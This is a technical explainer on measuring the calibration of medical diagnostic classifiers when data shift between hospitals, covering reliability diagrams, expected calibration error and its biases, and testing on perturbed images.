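# Reliability diagrams and calibration metrics for medical classifiers under distribution shift

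## Confidence, calibration and distribution shift

A medical classifier is a program that takes a patient's data, such as a photograph of a mole, a chest X-ray or a set of laboratory values, and returns a probability for each diagnosis it covers. A probability is more useful than a diagnosis alone because doctors can respond differently to different levels of risk. A dermatologist might remove a lesion with a 10% chance of being melanoma and leave one with a 1% chance. But this makes sense only if about one in ten of the lesions given a 10% probability are melanomas. Statisticians call this agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies calibration.

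Researchers usually measure calibration on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Clinicians then use the classifier on other patients, often in another hospital, with other equipment and in a later year. Any difference between the data used to develop a classifier and the data it is later used on is a distribution shift. A shift can worsen calibration even when the classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones as well as before.

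### From raw outputs to probabilities

A neural network that classifies images computes one number per class. These numbers, called logits, can take any value, and a last step turns them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the last step is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the logit. Logistic regression, which is common for patient records, uses the same function. For several classes, the last step is the softmax function, which takes the exponential of every logit and divides each by their sum, so that the results are positive and add up to one.

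A skin-lesion classifier with three classes might produce raw outputs of 2.0 for a benign mole, 1.0 for melanoma and 0.1 for a benign keratosis (a harmless scaly growth). Softmax exponentiates these to get 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, then divides each by their sum to get probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The disease probability is the probability of melanoma, 0.24. The confidence is the probability of the predicted class, here 0.66 for a benign mole. A clinician who biopsies when the disease probability is at least 10% would biopsy this lesion, even though the classifier predicts a benign mole.

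Most machine-learning work on calibration evaluates a model's confidence in its predicted class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, defined calibration using the largest softmax value, and *CalCErt* (2026), a method for medical images, still uses this definition.

Softmax makes a classifier's probabilities add up to one, but they can still be inaccurate. Guo and colleagues traced part of this problem to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by making its probabilities more extreme. In one of their networks, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. They worked with everyday photographs and the networks of 2017, so their result explains how miscalibration can arise, but not how large it is in any given medical classifier.

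### Two definitions of calibration

Let Y = 1 mean that the disease is present. A classifier's disease probabilities are calibrated if, for every value p,

P(Y = 1 | predicted probability = p) = p.

In words: gather all the patients who received 0.3, and three in ten of them have the disease. Nobody can check this for a single patient. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, compare it to a weather forecast, where one rainy day neither confirms nor refutes a 70% chance of rain but a long run of such days can. The version for confidence is

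P(predicted class is correct | confidence = p) = p,

so that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

Even with only two classes, a classifier's confidence can be calibrated when its disease probabilities are not. Confidence in this case is the larger of the disease probability and its complement, so predictions for patients with disease probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both have a confidence of 0.9. Suppose these two groups of patients are equally common, and that 20% of the first group and all of the second have the disease. The classifier is correct for 80% of the first group and 100% of the second, or 90% overall, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the first group's actual risk is twice what the classifier predicts, and a clinician who biopsies patients only when their predicted risk is at least 15% would biopsy none of that group.

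The averaging problem gets worse with many classes. Gupta and Ramdas give the example of a patient who is told that his most likely diagnosis is disease D, with probability 0.6. Confidence calibration guarantees only that, among all patients whose most likely diagnosis has probability 0.6, whatever the disease, 60% have the disease predicted for them. In their example, the predictions are correct for 20% of patients with one predicted disease and 100% of those with another, which averages to 60%. They found a milder form of the problem in a real network trained on photographs from ten classes. When the network's confidence was between 0.5 and 0.6, its overall accuracy matched almost exactly, but its accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted class and 0.9 for another. They propose checking calibration separately for each predicted class. For a clinician concerned with a single disease, the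 definition based on disease probability is already sufficient.

In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish four levels. The first and loosest requires only that the average predicted probability match the overall rate of disease. The definition above is the third level, "moderate" calibration. The fourth, "strong" calibration, requires the probability to be right for every combination of patient characteristics, which they call a utopian goal.

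### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well the predicted probabilities separate patients with the disease from those without it. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), also called the c-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

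A classifier can rank patients perfectly and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a classifier gives those 100 a probability of 0.4 and the rest 0.3. Its AUC is 1, but the actual disease rates in the two groups are 100% and 0%. A clinic that refers patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more would refer all 1,000. Conversely, a classifier that gives every patient 0.1 is calibrated on this group but has an AUC of 0.5.

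Discrimination and calibration can diverge in real models too. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, run on 2 million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a marginally better AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Anyone choosing by AUC would have picked the wrong model, and AUC is often the only measure available. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, notes that calibration is the measure that evaluations of machine-learning models most often omit.

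According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), discrimination depends on the distribution of the features given the outcome (what sick and healthy patients look like), while calibration depends on the distribution of the outcome given the features (what share of patients with the same features are sick). A change in the population can therefore affect one without affecting the other.

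### Kinds of distribution shift

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) group distribution shifts by what differs between the source site, where researchers developed the classifier, and the target site, where clinicians intend to use it.

Sometimes only the inputs change. The patients are the same, but the hospital has bought a new scanner, the pathology laboratory stains its slides darker, or the images are noisier. Castro and colleagues give the example of a prostate-cancer model developed on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and then used with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. Such changes can alter the features that a classifier uses to recognize disease. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, show a malignant skin lesion that looks paler and smoother, like a benign one,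 when they brighten the picture. A classifier may also have learned to use signs of the equipment in its predictions. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a network for hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when its developers compared fractures with non-fractures in patients of similar age, sex and symptoms, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched the type of scanner and other details of how the hospital had handled the examination. If a classifier's probabilities depend this heavily on the scanner, they are unlikely to remain reliable when the scanner is replaced.

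Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, can change even when the disease presents in the same way. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, which Van Calster and colleagues also discuss, 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. If malignant and benign tumours each look the same at both kinds of centre, a model calibrated at the oncology centres will have the same AUC at the others. Its predicted probabilities will be too high there, because a smaller fraction of the patients who receive any given prediction have a malignant tumour. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error.

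The patient mix can change in age, ethnicity, accompanying illnesses or the form of the disease itself. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated such changes with retinal photographs and found that performance dropped considerably among patients with other illnesses, which hospitals may not routinely record when they test a classifier. Castro and colleagues treat a change in the form of the disease as a separate and difficult type of shift, because a classifier that was not trained on a variant offers no basis for correcting its probabilities.

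Finally, the label definitions can change, so that the same patient counts as diseased at one site and healthy at another. Two hospitals may use different grading scales, or one may rely on trainees and the other on senior radiologists. Van Calster and colleagues report that seven expert radiologists who labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia all agreed on only 52. The "observed frequency" in the definition of calibration is then in dispute, and Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than relabelling the data.

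*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that these changes occur together more often than not. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) found every kind of change at once when they tested a mammography classifier developed at Duke University on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a software vendor.

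| | Duke (source) | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner makers | mostly GE | Hologic only | GE, Hologic and Siemens |
| Images from patients aged 50 or under | 17% | 30% | 10% |
| Malignant | 46% | 26% | 99.6% |
| Who labelled the edge of the mass | one radiologist | several, during routine screening | several, recording only whether it was spiculated |

The classifier's average malignancy score on the iCAD images was 0.51, although nearly all of them showed cancer. This gap is an extreme case, because the vendor had assembled the images for cancer detection and no clinic has such a high prevalence. The comparison also does not separate the possible causes. The malignancy AUC of all three models that Moffett and colleagues tested fell by between 0.08 and 0.19 at Emory, with overlapping confidence intervals, and any of the differences in the table could have contributed.

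Several changes can also combine over time to worsen calibration within one region. Van Calster and colleagues follow EuroSCORE, a model for the risk of death after heart surgery, over ten years in Britain and Ireland. At the start, it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, when the true figure was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and the true figure was 2.8%. Predictions rose because patients had become older, while better care may have reduced deaths. The AUC showed no systematic decline.

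### Calibration belongs to a model and a population

Calibration depends on the population. Suppose two groups of patients all receive a disease probability of 0.8, but 90% of group A and 50% of group B have the disease. At the source site, these patients are 75% group A and 25% group B. Of every 1,000, 675 from group A and 125 from group B have the disease, 800 in all, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated at this value. At the target site, the mix is 25% group A and 75% group B. Of every 1,000, 225 from group A and 375 from group B have the disease, so the observed rate is 0.6.

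The classifier has not changed, and neither has anything within either group. If w is the share of group A, the observed rate is 0.5 + 0.4w, which equals 0.8 only when w is 0.75. The classifier was calibrated at the source site only because it underestimated the rate by 0.1 for three quarters of the patients and overestimated it by 0.3 for the rest, and these errors happened to cancel. Calibration therefore depends on the population as well as the classifier. Replacing 0.8 with 0.6 would restore calibration at the target site, but the prediction would still be wrong for both groups.

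If the inputs reveal which group a patient belongs to, a better classifier could avoid this problem by giving 0.9 to group A and 0.5 to group B. It would then stay calibrated however the mix of groups changed. Strong calibration provides this stability, consistent with Castro and colleagues' point that a changed patient mix does not harm a model that has the right probability for every input. But strong calibration is hard to achieve. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) explains that each added characteristic splits the patients into smaller subgroups, until each has too few patients to check calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore treats strong calibration as unattainable and suggests separate calibration plots for chosen subgroups.

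Some differences do not appear in the inputs. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict death from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine and would dangerously overestimate the risk afterwards. If vaccination status is not among its inputs, the model gives two patients with the same scan the same probability, even if only one of them is vaccinated.

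Calibration over a whole population also doesn't ensure that a model is useful for each group within it. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) constructs a population of 50 men and 50 women in which a calibrated model does better overall than treating everyone or treating no one. Among the men, it does worse than treating no one, and among the women, it does worse than treating everyone. The example is artificial, but it requires only cancelling errors like those described above.

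Researchers hold three views on how to measure calibration when the population or the images may change. The first is to repeat the test on perturbed copies of the test images, with added noise, blur or lower contrast. *CalCErt*, for example, bounds how far calibration can move under small alterations. The second, held by Van Calster and colleagues, is to draw a calibration curve at every clinical site and keep checking it over time. The third is that calibration means little unless it is judged together with accuracy and error ranking (whether wrong predictions receive lower confidence than correct ones), since, as Bungert and colleagues point out, a perfectly calibrated classifier can still make many errors that nobody catches. Researchers disagree on four questions: whether calibration on clean data holds at new sites, whether artificial perturbations stand in for real clinical changes,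 whether anyone can estimate or repair calibration without labels from the new site, and when miscalibration changes a clinical decision.

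## Building a reliability diagram from clean test data

A reliability diagram shows how often a classifier's predictions are right at each level of confidence. Researchers usually draw the first one from a clean test set, which is unaltered, held-out data from the source site. To tell whether calibration has worsened at a new hospital or on noisier images, they compare the new results with this first diagram and its calibration score.

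### From rain forecasts to neural networks

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the reliability diagram to a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Hallenbeck grouped the forecasts by their stated chance of rain, in steps of ten percentage points, and listed how often it rained in each group. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts of 40% to 49%, or 53% of the time. *Calibrate* (2022) describes the reliability diagram as a line plot of Hallenbeck's table. By the 1970s, Murphy and Winkler were drawing such plots for weather forecasts and calling calibration "reliability".

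Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana drew reliability diagrams for machine-learning classifiers in 2005 and found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were poorly calibrated. On photographs from 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a 5-layer network of 1990s design. Their paper made the diagram and the score popular in deep learning, but its finding holds less well for some later designs. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training calibrated networks, cites a 2021 comparison in which Vision Transformers and another recent design were both accurate and well calibrated.

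### Drawing the diagram

The analyst first sets aside labelled cases that were not used to train the classifier, choose between versions of it, or fit a correction such as temperature scaling (dividing the raw outputs by one fitted number). Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, tested a corrected network on everyday photographs, using 20,000 images to fit the correction, 5,000 to choose the bins and another 25,000 to measure the error. Medical data also need to be split by patient, because one patient often supplies many images. The BreakHis collection of breast-tissue images, for example, has 7,909 images from only 82 patients. Nayak and Panicker (2026), in *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer detection*, split it by patient so that no one's tissue appeared in both the training and test data.

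The held-out cases also need a realistic prevalence. *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification tasks* (Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani, 2022) tested a tuberculosis classifier on 100 X-rays with signs of the disease and 100 normal ones. As with the ovarian tumours, probabilities calibrated on such a set would be too high in a clinic where the disease is rarer.

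Next, the analyst freezes the classifier in the form that clinicians will use. Nayak and Panicker did not do this. They reported accuracy for fully trained image networks but measured calibration on versions trained on a shorter schedule with most layers fixed. They acknowledge the difference, but their calibration figures still do not describe the networks whose accuracy they reported.

The frozen classifier then processes every held-out case, and the analyst records its confidence and whether the prediction was correct. Few cases share exactly the same confidence, so the analyst groups cases with similar confidence into bins. Each bin becomes one point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration.

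Some older plots put each point at the centre of its bin instead. Silva Filho and colleagues use a two-bin example to show how misleading this can be. Suppose four patients have a predicted disease probability of 0 and one of them is ill, while four others have a predicted probability of 1 and three are ill. Points at the bin centres, 0.25 and 0.75, fall on the diagonal, although the predictions differ from the observed rates by 0.25 in both groups.

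Finally, the analyst adds to the diagram the number of cases in each bin and a confidence interval for the bin's accuracy. For accuracy a in a bin of n cases, a simple 95% interval is a ± 1.96 × √(a(1−a)/n). This interval is too narrow when many of the cases come from the same few patients, because predictions for the same patient's images tend to be right or wrong together. Published diagrams often lack these counts and intervals. Nayak and Panicker checked the bin counts but left them out of their figures to save space, so readers cannot tell which points depend on only a few patients.

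For example, a classifier might decide whether each of 1,000 clean chest X-rays shows pneumonia. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so five bins of width 0.1 cover the whole range.

| Confidence | X-rays | Mean confidence | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.422–0.698 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.464–0.736 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
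| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.610–0.790 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.745–0.855 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.933–0.967 | 0.02 | 0.0120 |

A point below the diagonal means the classifier is overconfident at that level, because it is right less often than its confidence implies, and a point above means it is underconfident. Here the first point is slightly above and the other four are below. Only the last point's interval does not include the diagonal. The three gaps of 0.05 look worse on the plot, but they come from fewer X-rays and could each be due to chance, although the interval at 0.85 barely reaches the diagonal.

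When the horizontal axis shows disease probability, a point below the diagonal means only that the predicted risk is too high. If a classifier's probabilities are too extreme, its low-risk patients are ill more often than predicted and its high-risk patients less often, so the points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Probabilities that are too close to the middle produce the reverse pattern.

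### Expected calibration error and its variants

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With N cases in M bins, and n_m cases in bin m,

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − mean confidence_m|, summed over m = 1 to M.

For the X-rays, the last column of the table adds up to 0.030, so on average the classifier's accuracy differs from its confidence by 3 percentage points. The top bin has one of the smallest gaps but contributes the most to this total, because it holds 600 of the 1,000 cases. ECE ignores the direction of each gap. In this example nearly all of the total comes from overconfidence, since the overall mean confidence of 0.887 is 0.029 higher than the accuracy of 0.858.

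Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 0.05 here. It is meant for high-risk uses, where the worst error matters more than the average, but a single case can determine it. If a bin holds only one X-ray, and the model classified it wrongly with a confidence of 0.9, the maximum calibration error is at least 0.9. On a test set of a few hundred patients, it often mainly measures the gap in the bin with the fewest cases.

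Class-wise calibration error uses the probabilities for every class, including those the classifier did not predict. The analyst computes an ECE for each class by comparing the probability given to it with how often it occurs, then averages the ECEs. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 cases and three classes. The class ECEs are 0.187, 0.147 and 0.202, which gives a class-wise error of 0.179, while the ECE based on confidence is 0.212.

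Papers often report any of these as "ECE". Nayak and Panicker bin the probability of a malignant tumour, so theirs is an ECE of disease probability, although they call the observed frequency "accuracy". In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (2022), Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues weight each bin by its width instead of its number of cases, which would give the 50 X-rays in the lowest bin as much influence as the 600 in the highest. Two published values are comparable only if they use the same definition.

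### How the average hides a rare disease

An ECE based on confidence ignores every disease that is not the top prediction. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. If 1,000 patients receive these probabilities, and 500 turn out to have a benign tumour, 200 the cancer and 300 something else, the top prediction is correct for half of them. The ECE is therefore zero, even though the cancer is twice as common as predicted. Class-wise error detects this because the gaps for the three classes are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.067.

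Class-wise error can also miss poor calibration for a rare disease, because it too is an average over all patients. Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 people. It gives 9,900 of them a disease probability of 0.01, and 99 of these are ill, as predicted. It flags the other 100 with a probability of 0.6, and 90 of these are ill. The probability for the flagged group is 0.3 too low, but the group is only 1% of the total, so the ECE and class-wise error are both 0.003. The problem becomes obvious only when the analyst checks the flagged patients separately, as Gupta and Ramdas recommend for each predicted class.

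The direction of the error in this example is typical of classifiers trained on unbalanced data, according to Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*. Such a classifier tends to mistake rare classes for common ones and seldom the reverse. When it does predict a rare class, it is therefore usually right, so its confidence is too low for rare classes and too high for common ones. A single temperature for all classes moves both in the same direction, so correcting the common classes makes the rare ones worse. Li and colleagues illustrate this with deliberately unbalanced sets of everyday photographs, which don't show how large the effect is in any particular clinic. *VOLTA* mentions Calzone, a 2025 Python package that can check for the problem by computing calibration error separately for each class, and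 that also draws error bars.

### Choosing the bins

The ECE of a given classifier on a given test set depends on the choice of bins. Wide bins can hide errors because overconfidence in one half of a bin cancels underconfidence in the other when the bin is averaged. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error, and they construct a case in which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49. Their test on everyday photographs gave a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins suggested that the true value was at least twice that.

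Equal-width bins, as in the X-ray table, are easy to read. Their edges are also the same for every test set, so two diagrams cover the same ranges of confidence. But many classifiers give most of their predictions a confidence near 1, which leaves the lower bins almost empty.

Equal-count bins avoid this by moving the edges until every bin holds the same number of cases. With five such bins, the 1,000 X-rays divide into groups of 200. The lowest group merges the first three rows of the table and has a mean confidence of 0.675 and an accuracy of 0.64. The next is the 0.8–0.9 row, unchanged, and the remaining three divide up the top 600. If the classifier is overconfident throughout that top range, the ECE falls slightly to 0.029, because the small underconfidence in the first row cancels some of the overconfidence in the next two. The merging affects the diagram more than the score. A single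 point now represents every confidence from 0.5 to 0.8, so a clinician would learn little about uncertain cases from it.

Equal-count bins work better for estimating the error, though. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated classifiers whose true calibration error they knew, and equal-count bins gave closer estimates with every binned estimator they tried. Fifteen equal-width bins were still the most common choice when they wrote, and Nayak and Panicker used ten equal-width bins as recently as September 2026. An analyst can reasonably use equal-width bins for the plot and equal-count bins for the score.

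### Why a perfectly calibrated classifier scores above zero

More bins show more detail but leave fewer cases in each, and chance then pushes the ECE up. If a perfectly calibrated classifier assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of 70 X-rays, the expected number of correct predictions is 66.5. The actual number must be whole, so the smallest possible gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.007, with 66 or 67 correct. Most samples will have a larger gap. Because ECE uses absolute values, bins with accuracy that is too high by chance cannot offset bins where it is too low.

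The size of the effect follows from the binomial distribution. In a bin of n cases with true accuracy a, the observed accuracy varies around a with a standard deviation of √(a(1−a)/n). For a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the centre is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. So

expected gap from chance ≈ 0.8 × √(a(1−a)/n).

With 70 cases, the expected gap from sampling noise is 0.021 at an accuracy of 0.95 and 0.045 at an accuracy of 0.65. The gap grows as accuracy falls towards one half, though the formula is rough when a bin contains only a few errors. Reducing the gap to 0.01 takes about 300 cases in a bin at the higher accuracy and about 1,450 at the lower. ECE will therefore rise somewhat when a classifier makes more mistakes on noisy copies of X-rays than on the clean originals, even if its calibration has not changed.

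The formula gives a total of 0.016 when applied to each row of the X-ray table, with the mean confidence used as the true accuracy. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the same confidences would therefore score 0.016 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. The measured 0.030 is roughly two and a half standard deviations above that, so some of the miscalibration is probably real. If the analyst had split every bin into three equal parts to get the usual 15 bins, the average score for a perfectly calibrated classifier would have been about 0.028, and a score of 0.030 would have been little evidence of miscalibration.

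Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated the same bias on a larger scale. They fitted curves to the confidences of a network that classifies everyday photographs, then generated outcomes to match, so that the simulated classifier was perfectly calibrated. Over a million simulated samples, the standard ECE consistently indicated substantial miscalibration. This bias can also lead to the wrong choice of correction method. For ten real networks, they used each estimator to choose among three correction methods. The choice based on the standard ECE matched their best estimate of the right one for three networks, while the choice based on their own estimator matched it for seven. That best estimate also came from fitted curves, so the comparison favours their estimator but is not conclusive.

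Medical test sets are often small enough for this to matter. Nayak and Panicker found ECEs between 0.053 and 0.082 for five networks on breast ultrasound images, higher than for nearly all their networks on microscope images of breast tissue. They note that the small ultrasound collection makes the estimates more variable. A small sample also raises the expected ECE. Their test set was 30% of 780 images, or 234, an average of about 23 in each of ten bins. With that many images, a perfectly calibrated classifier whose disease probabilities were spread evenly over the bins would still have an ECE of about 0.065. Real probabilities usually gather near 0 and 1, where a perfectly calibrated classifier would have a lower ECE, so some of the ultrasound error may be genuine, though the published figures don't show how much.

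### Correcting for chance, and what each correction costs

The easiest check is to simulate the ECE that chance alone would produce in a perfectly calibrated classifier. The analyst keeps the classifier's confidences, randomly marks each prediction correct with probability equal to its confidence, recomputes the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. If the real ECE exceeds nearly all the simulated ones, chance is unlikely to explain it. Consistency resampling, a related method by Bröcker and Smith, also resamples the cases and gives a range for each point in the diagram. Simulation takes only computing time, but it doesn't show how large the true error is.

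Bias-corrected ECE does estimate the size. Kumar and colleagues took the estimator from meteorology. It replaces the absolute gap in each bin by the squared gap, minus the part that chance would produce:

(accuracy − mean confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1).

In the top bin of X-rays, the corrected squared gap is 0.000400 − 0.000079 = 0.000321. In the second bin, which has only 50 cases, it is 0.0025 − 0.0049 = −0.0024. This is negative because the observed squared gap is smaller than the one expected from chance alone. The weighted sum over all five bins is 0.0002, and its square root is 0.014. Without the correction, the result is 0.033.

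Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimator, while it grows in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one. The corrected estimate is not comparable with published ECEs, because it is the root of averaged squared gaps and ECE is an average of absolute gaps. The sum can also be negative for a well-calibrated classifier, in which case it has no real square root. The correction cannot recover errors that cancel within a bin.

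The estimator that Roelofs and colleagues propose chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. In their simulations, it was less biased than the meteorological correction for miscalibrated classifiers, but the correction did better for perfectly calibrated ones. An analyst doesn't know in advance which kind of classifier they have, so it is prudent to report both estimates. The method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption for test data that resemble the training data and explicitly exclude shifts between the two, so it is safer on a clean test set than at a new hospital.

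Isotonic regression applies the same assumption to the diagram. It finds the rising step function that best fits the outcomes, which sets the bin edges and heights together. Suppose six patients, in order of increasing predicted disease probability, have the outcomes healthy, ill, healthy, healthy, ill, ill. The second patient breaks the rising order, so the method pools that patient with the next two, and the fitted frequencies become 0 for the first patient, 1/3 for the next three, and 1 for the last two. Plotting these against the predicted probabilities gives a reliability diagram without any choice of bins. To add a consistency band, the analyst simulates outcomes from the predicted probabilities many times, refits the steps each time, and shades the range that contains most of the results. Where the real curve leaves the band, chance is unlikely to explain the deviation. The method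 has two limitations. One or two patients at either end can force the curve to 0 or 1, as in this example, and a true dip in disease frequency at high predicted probabilities would appear as a flat step.

Kernel smoothing uses a sliding average that gives nearby cases the most weight. The curve has no jumps at bin edges, and its average distance from the diagonal serves as a smoothed calibration error. But the analyst must still choose the kernel's width, which sets how close a case must be to count as nearby. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues point out that this is the same problem as choosing bins, since a wide kernel blurs real detail and a narrow one leaves too much noise. Cases close to a confidence of 1, where medical classifiers often put most of their predictions, have neighbours on only one side, which can distort the curve there.

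Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend plotting cumulative differences to avoid choosing a bin width. The analyst sorts the cases by confidence, subtracts each case's confidence from its outcome (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one), and plots the running total of these differences divided by the total number of cases. The line is nearly flat if the classifier is perfectly calibrated and slopes downwards where the classifier is overconfident. The slope over any stretch equals the average miscalibration there. For the X-rays, the plotted value is +0.0005 after the first bin, then −0.002, −0.007, −0.017 and −0.029 after the next four.

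The distance between the highest and lowest points of the line summarises the error, here about 0.030. A formula gives the average value that chance alone would produce, about 0.015 for these confidences, and this floor shrinks towards zero as the test set grows. The method has no settings that an analyst could adjust to get a better result, which Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues consider important for regulators. The plot is harder to read because readers have to judge slopes instead of heights, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues concede that the approach is unconventional. Errors that alternate in direction over short stretches also largely cancel out.

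Removing the bins does not solve the problem of the rare disease either. In the screening example, the 100 flagged patients would move the cumulative line by 0.003, while chance alone produces a range of about 0.002. When the same patients are analyzed separately, their observed frequency is 0.9 and their predicted probability is 0.6, a difference of about six standard deviations.

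## First view: test calibration again on perturbed inputs

The first view is that researchers should degrade the clean test images on purpose and measure calibration again.

### The case for perturbing the test set

Testing a classifier on worse images normally requires a hospital to collect them and ask experts to label them. An analyst can instead create a perturbed test set by altering the clean images with a few lines of code and keeping their labels, because adding noise to an X-ray doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia.

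The perturbation is also the only thing that differs between the two tests. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses corrupted images because they change the input while the task stays fixed. At a new hospital, several things may change at once, as in the mammography comparison between Duke and Emory. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes a corrupted image as the result of the clean image, the type of corruption and its severity. The analyst controls the type and severity exactly, so they can see the noise level at which calibration starts to fail.

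The test is also repeatable. *CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives the random noise for each image from that image's identifier, so every classifier it compares receives the same altered image. Developers can run the whole test before any patient depends on the result.

### The study that made the test standard

Most later tests follow a benchmark that Ovadia, Nado and colleagues introduced in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They argued that evaluating probabilities is most meaningful under distribution shift, because corrections such as temperature scaling work well on clean data but can fail after even a mild change in the input. In their main experiments, they trained networks on clean images from two collections of everyday photographs, CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet. They then tested the networks on 80 altered versions of each test set, using 16 types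 of corruption at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed these corruptions to test accuracy.

Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of producing probabilities. An ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. Dropout averages many predictions from a single network, with random parts of it switched off each time. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over the altered versions.

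| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration worsened with severity for every method, and better calibration on clean images did not usually mean better calibration on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low for mild corruptions but not for severe ones, because it applies the same correction to every image. Suppose a two-class network gives a raw output of 3.0 and the fitted temperature is 1.5. The confidence is then 0.88 whether the image is clean or noisy, even if the network is right much less often on noisy images with that output.

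Temperature scaling still did better than no correction on both collections. It did worse than no correction on a dataset of online ad clicks, where the shift came from randomly replacing categories. Its median ECE there was 0.113, compared with 0.097 without correction. Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

Later work found that the size of the problem depends on the network. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, averaged ECE over clean images and five severities of corruption. Without correction, a 152-layer network had an average ECE of 0.105 on ImageNet, while a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset had 0.038. Temperature scaling lowered the 152-layer network's ECE to 0.045 but raised the transformer's slightly, to 0.042.

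Tomani and colleagues also proposed a correction that depends on the image, lowering the confidence when the network's internal features for that image are far from those of its training images. Combined with temperature scaling, it brought the 152-layer network down to 0.035. The transformer scored 0.038, the same as with no correction.

### How to run the test

The analyst first freezes everything that turns an image into a probability, including the network's weights, the preprocessing and any recalibration, such as a temperature fitted on clean images. The test is meant to measure how the classifier would behave when the noise first appeared. Refitting the temperature on labelled noisy images would instead measure how well someone could repair the classifier afterwards.

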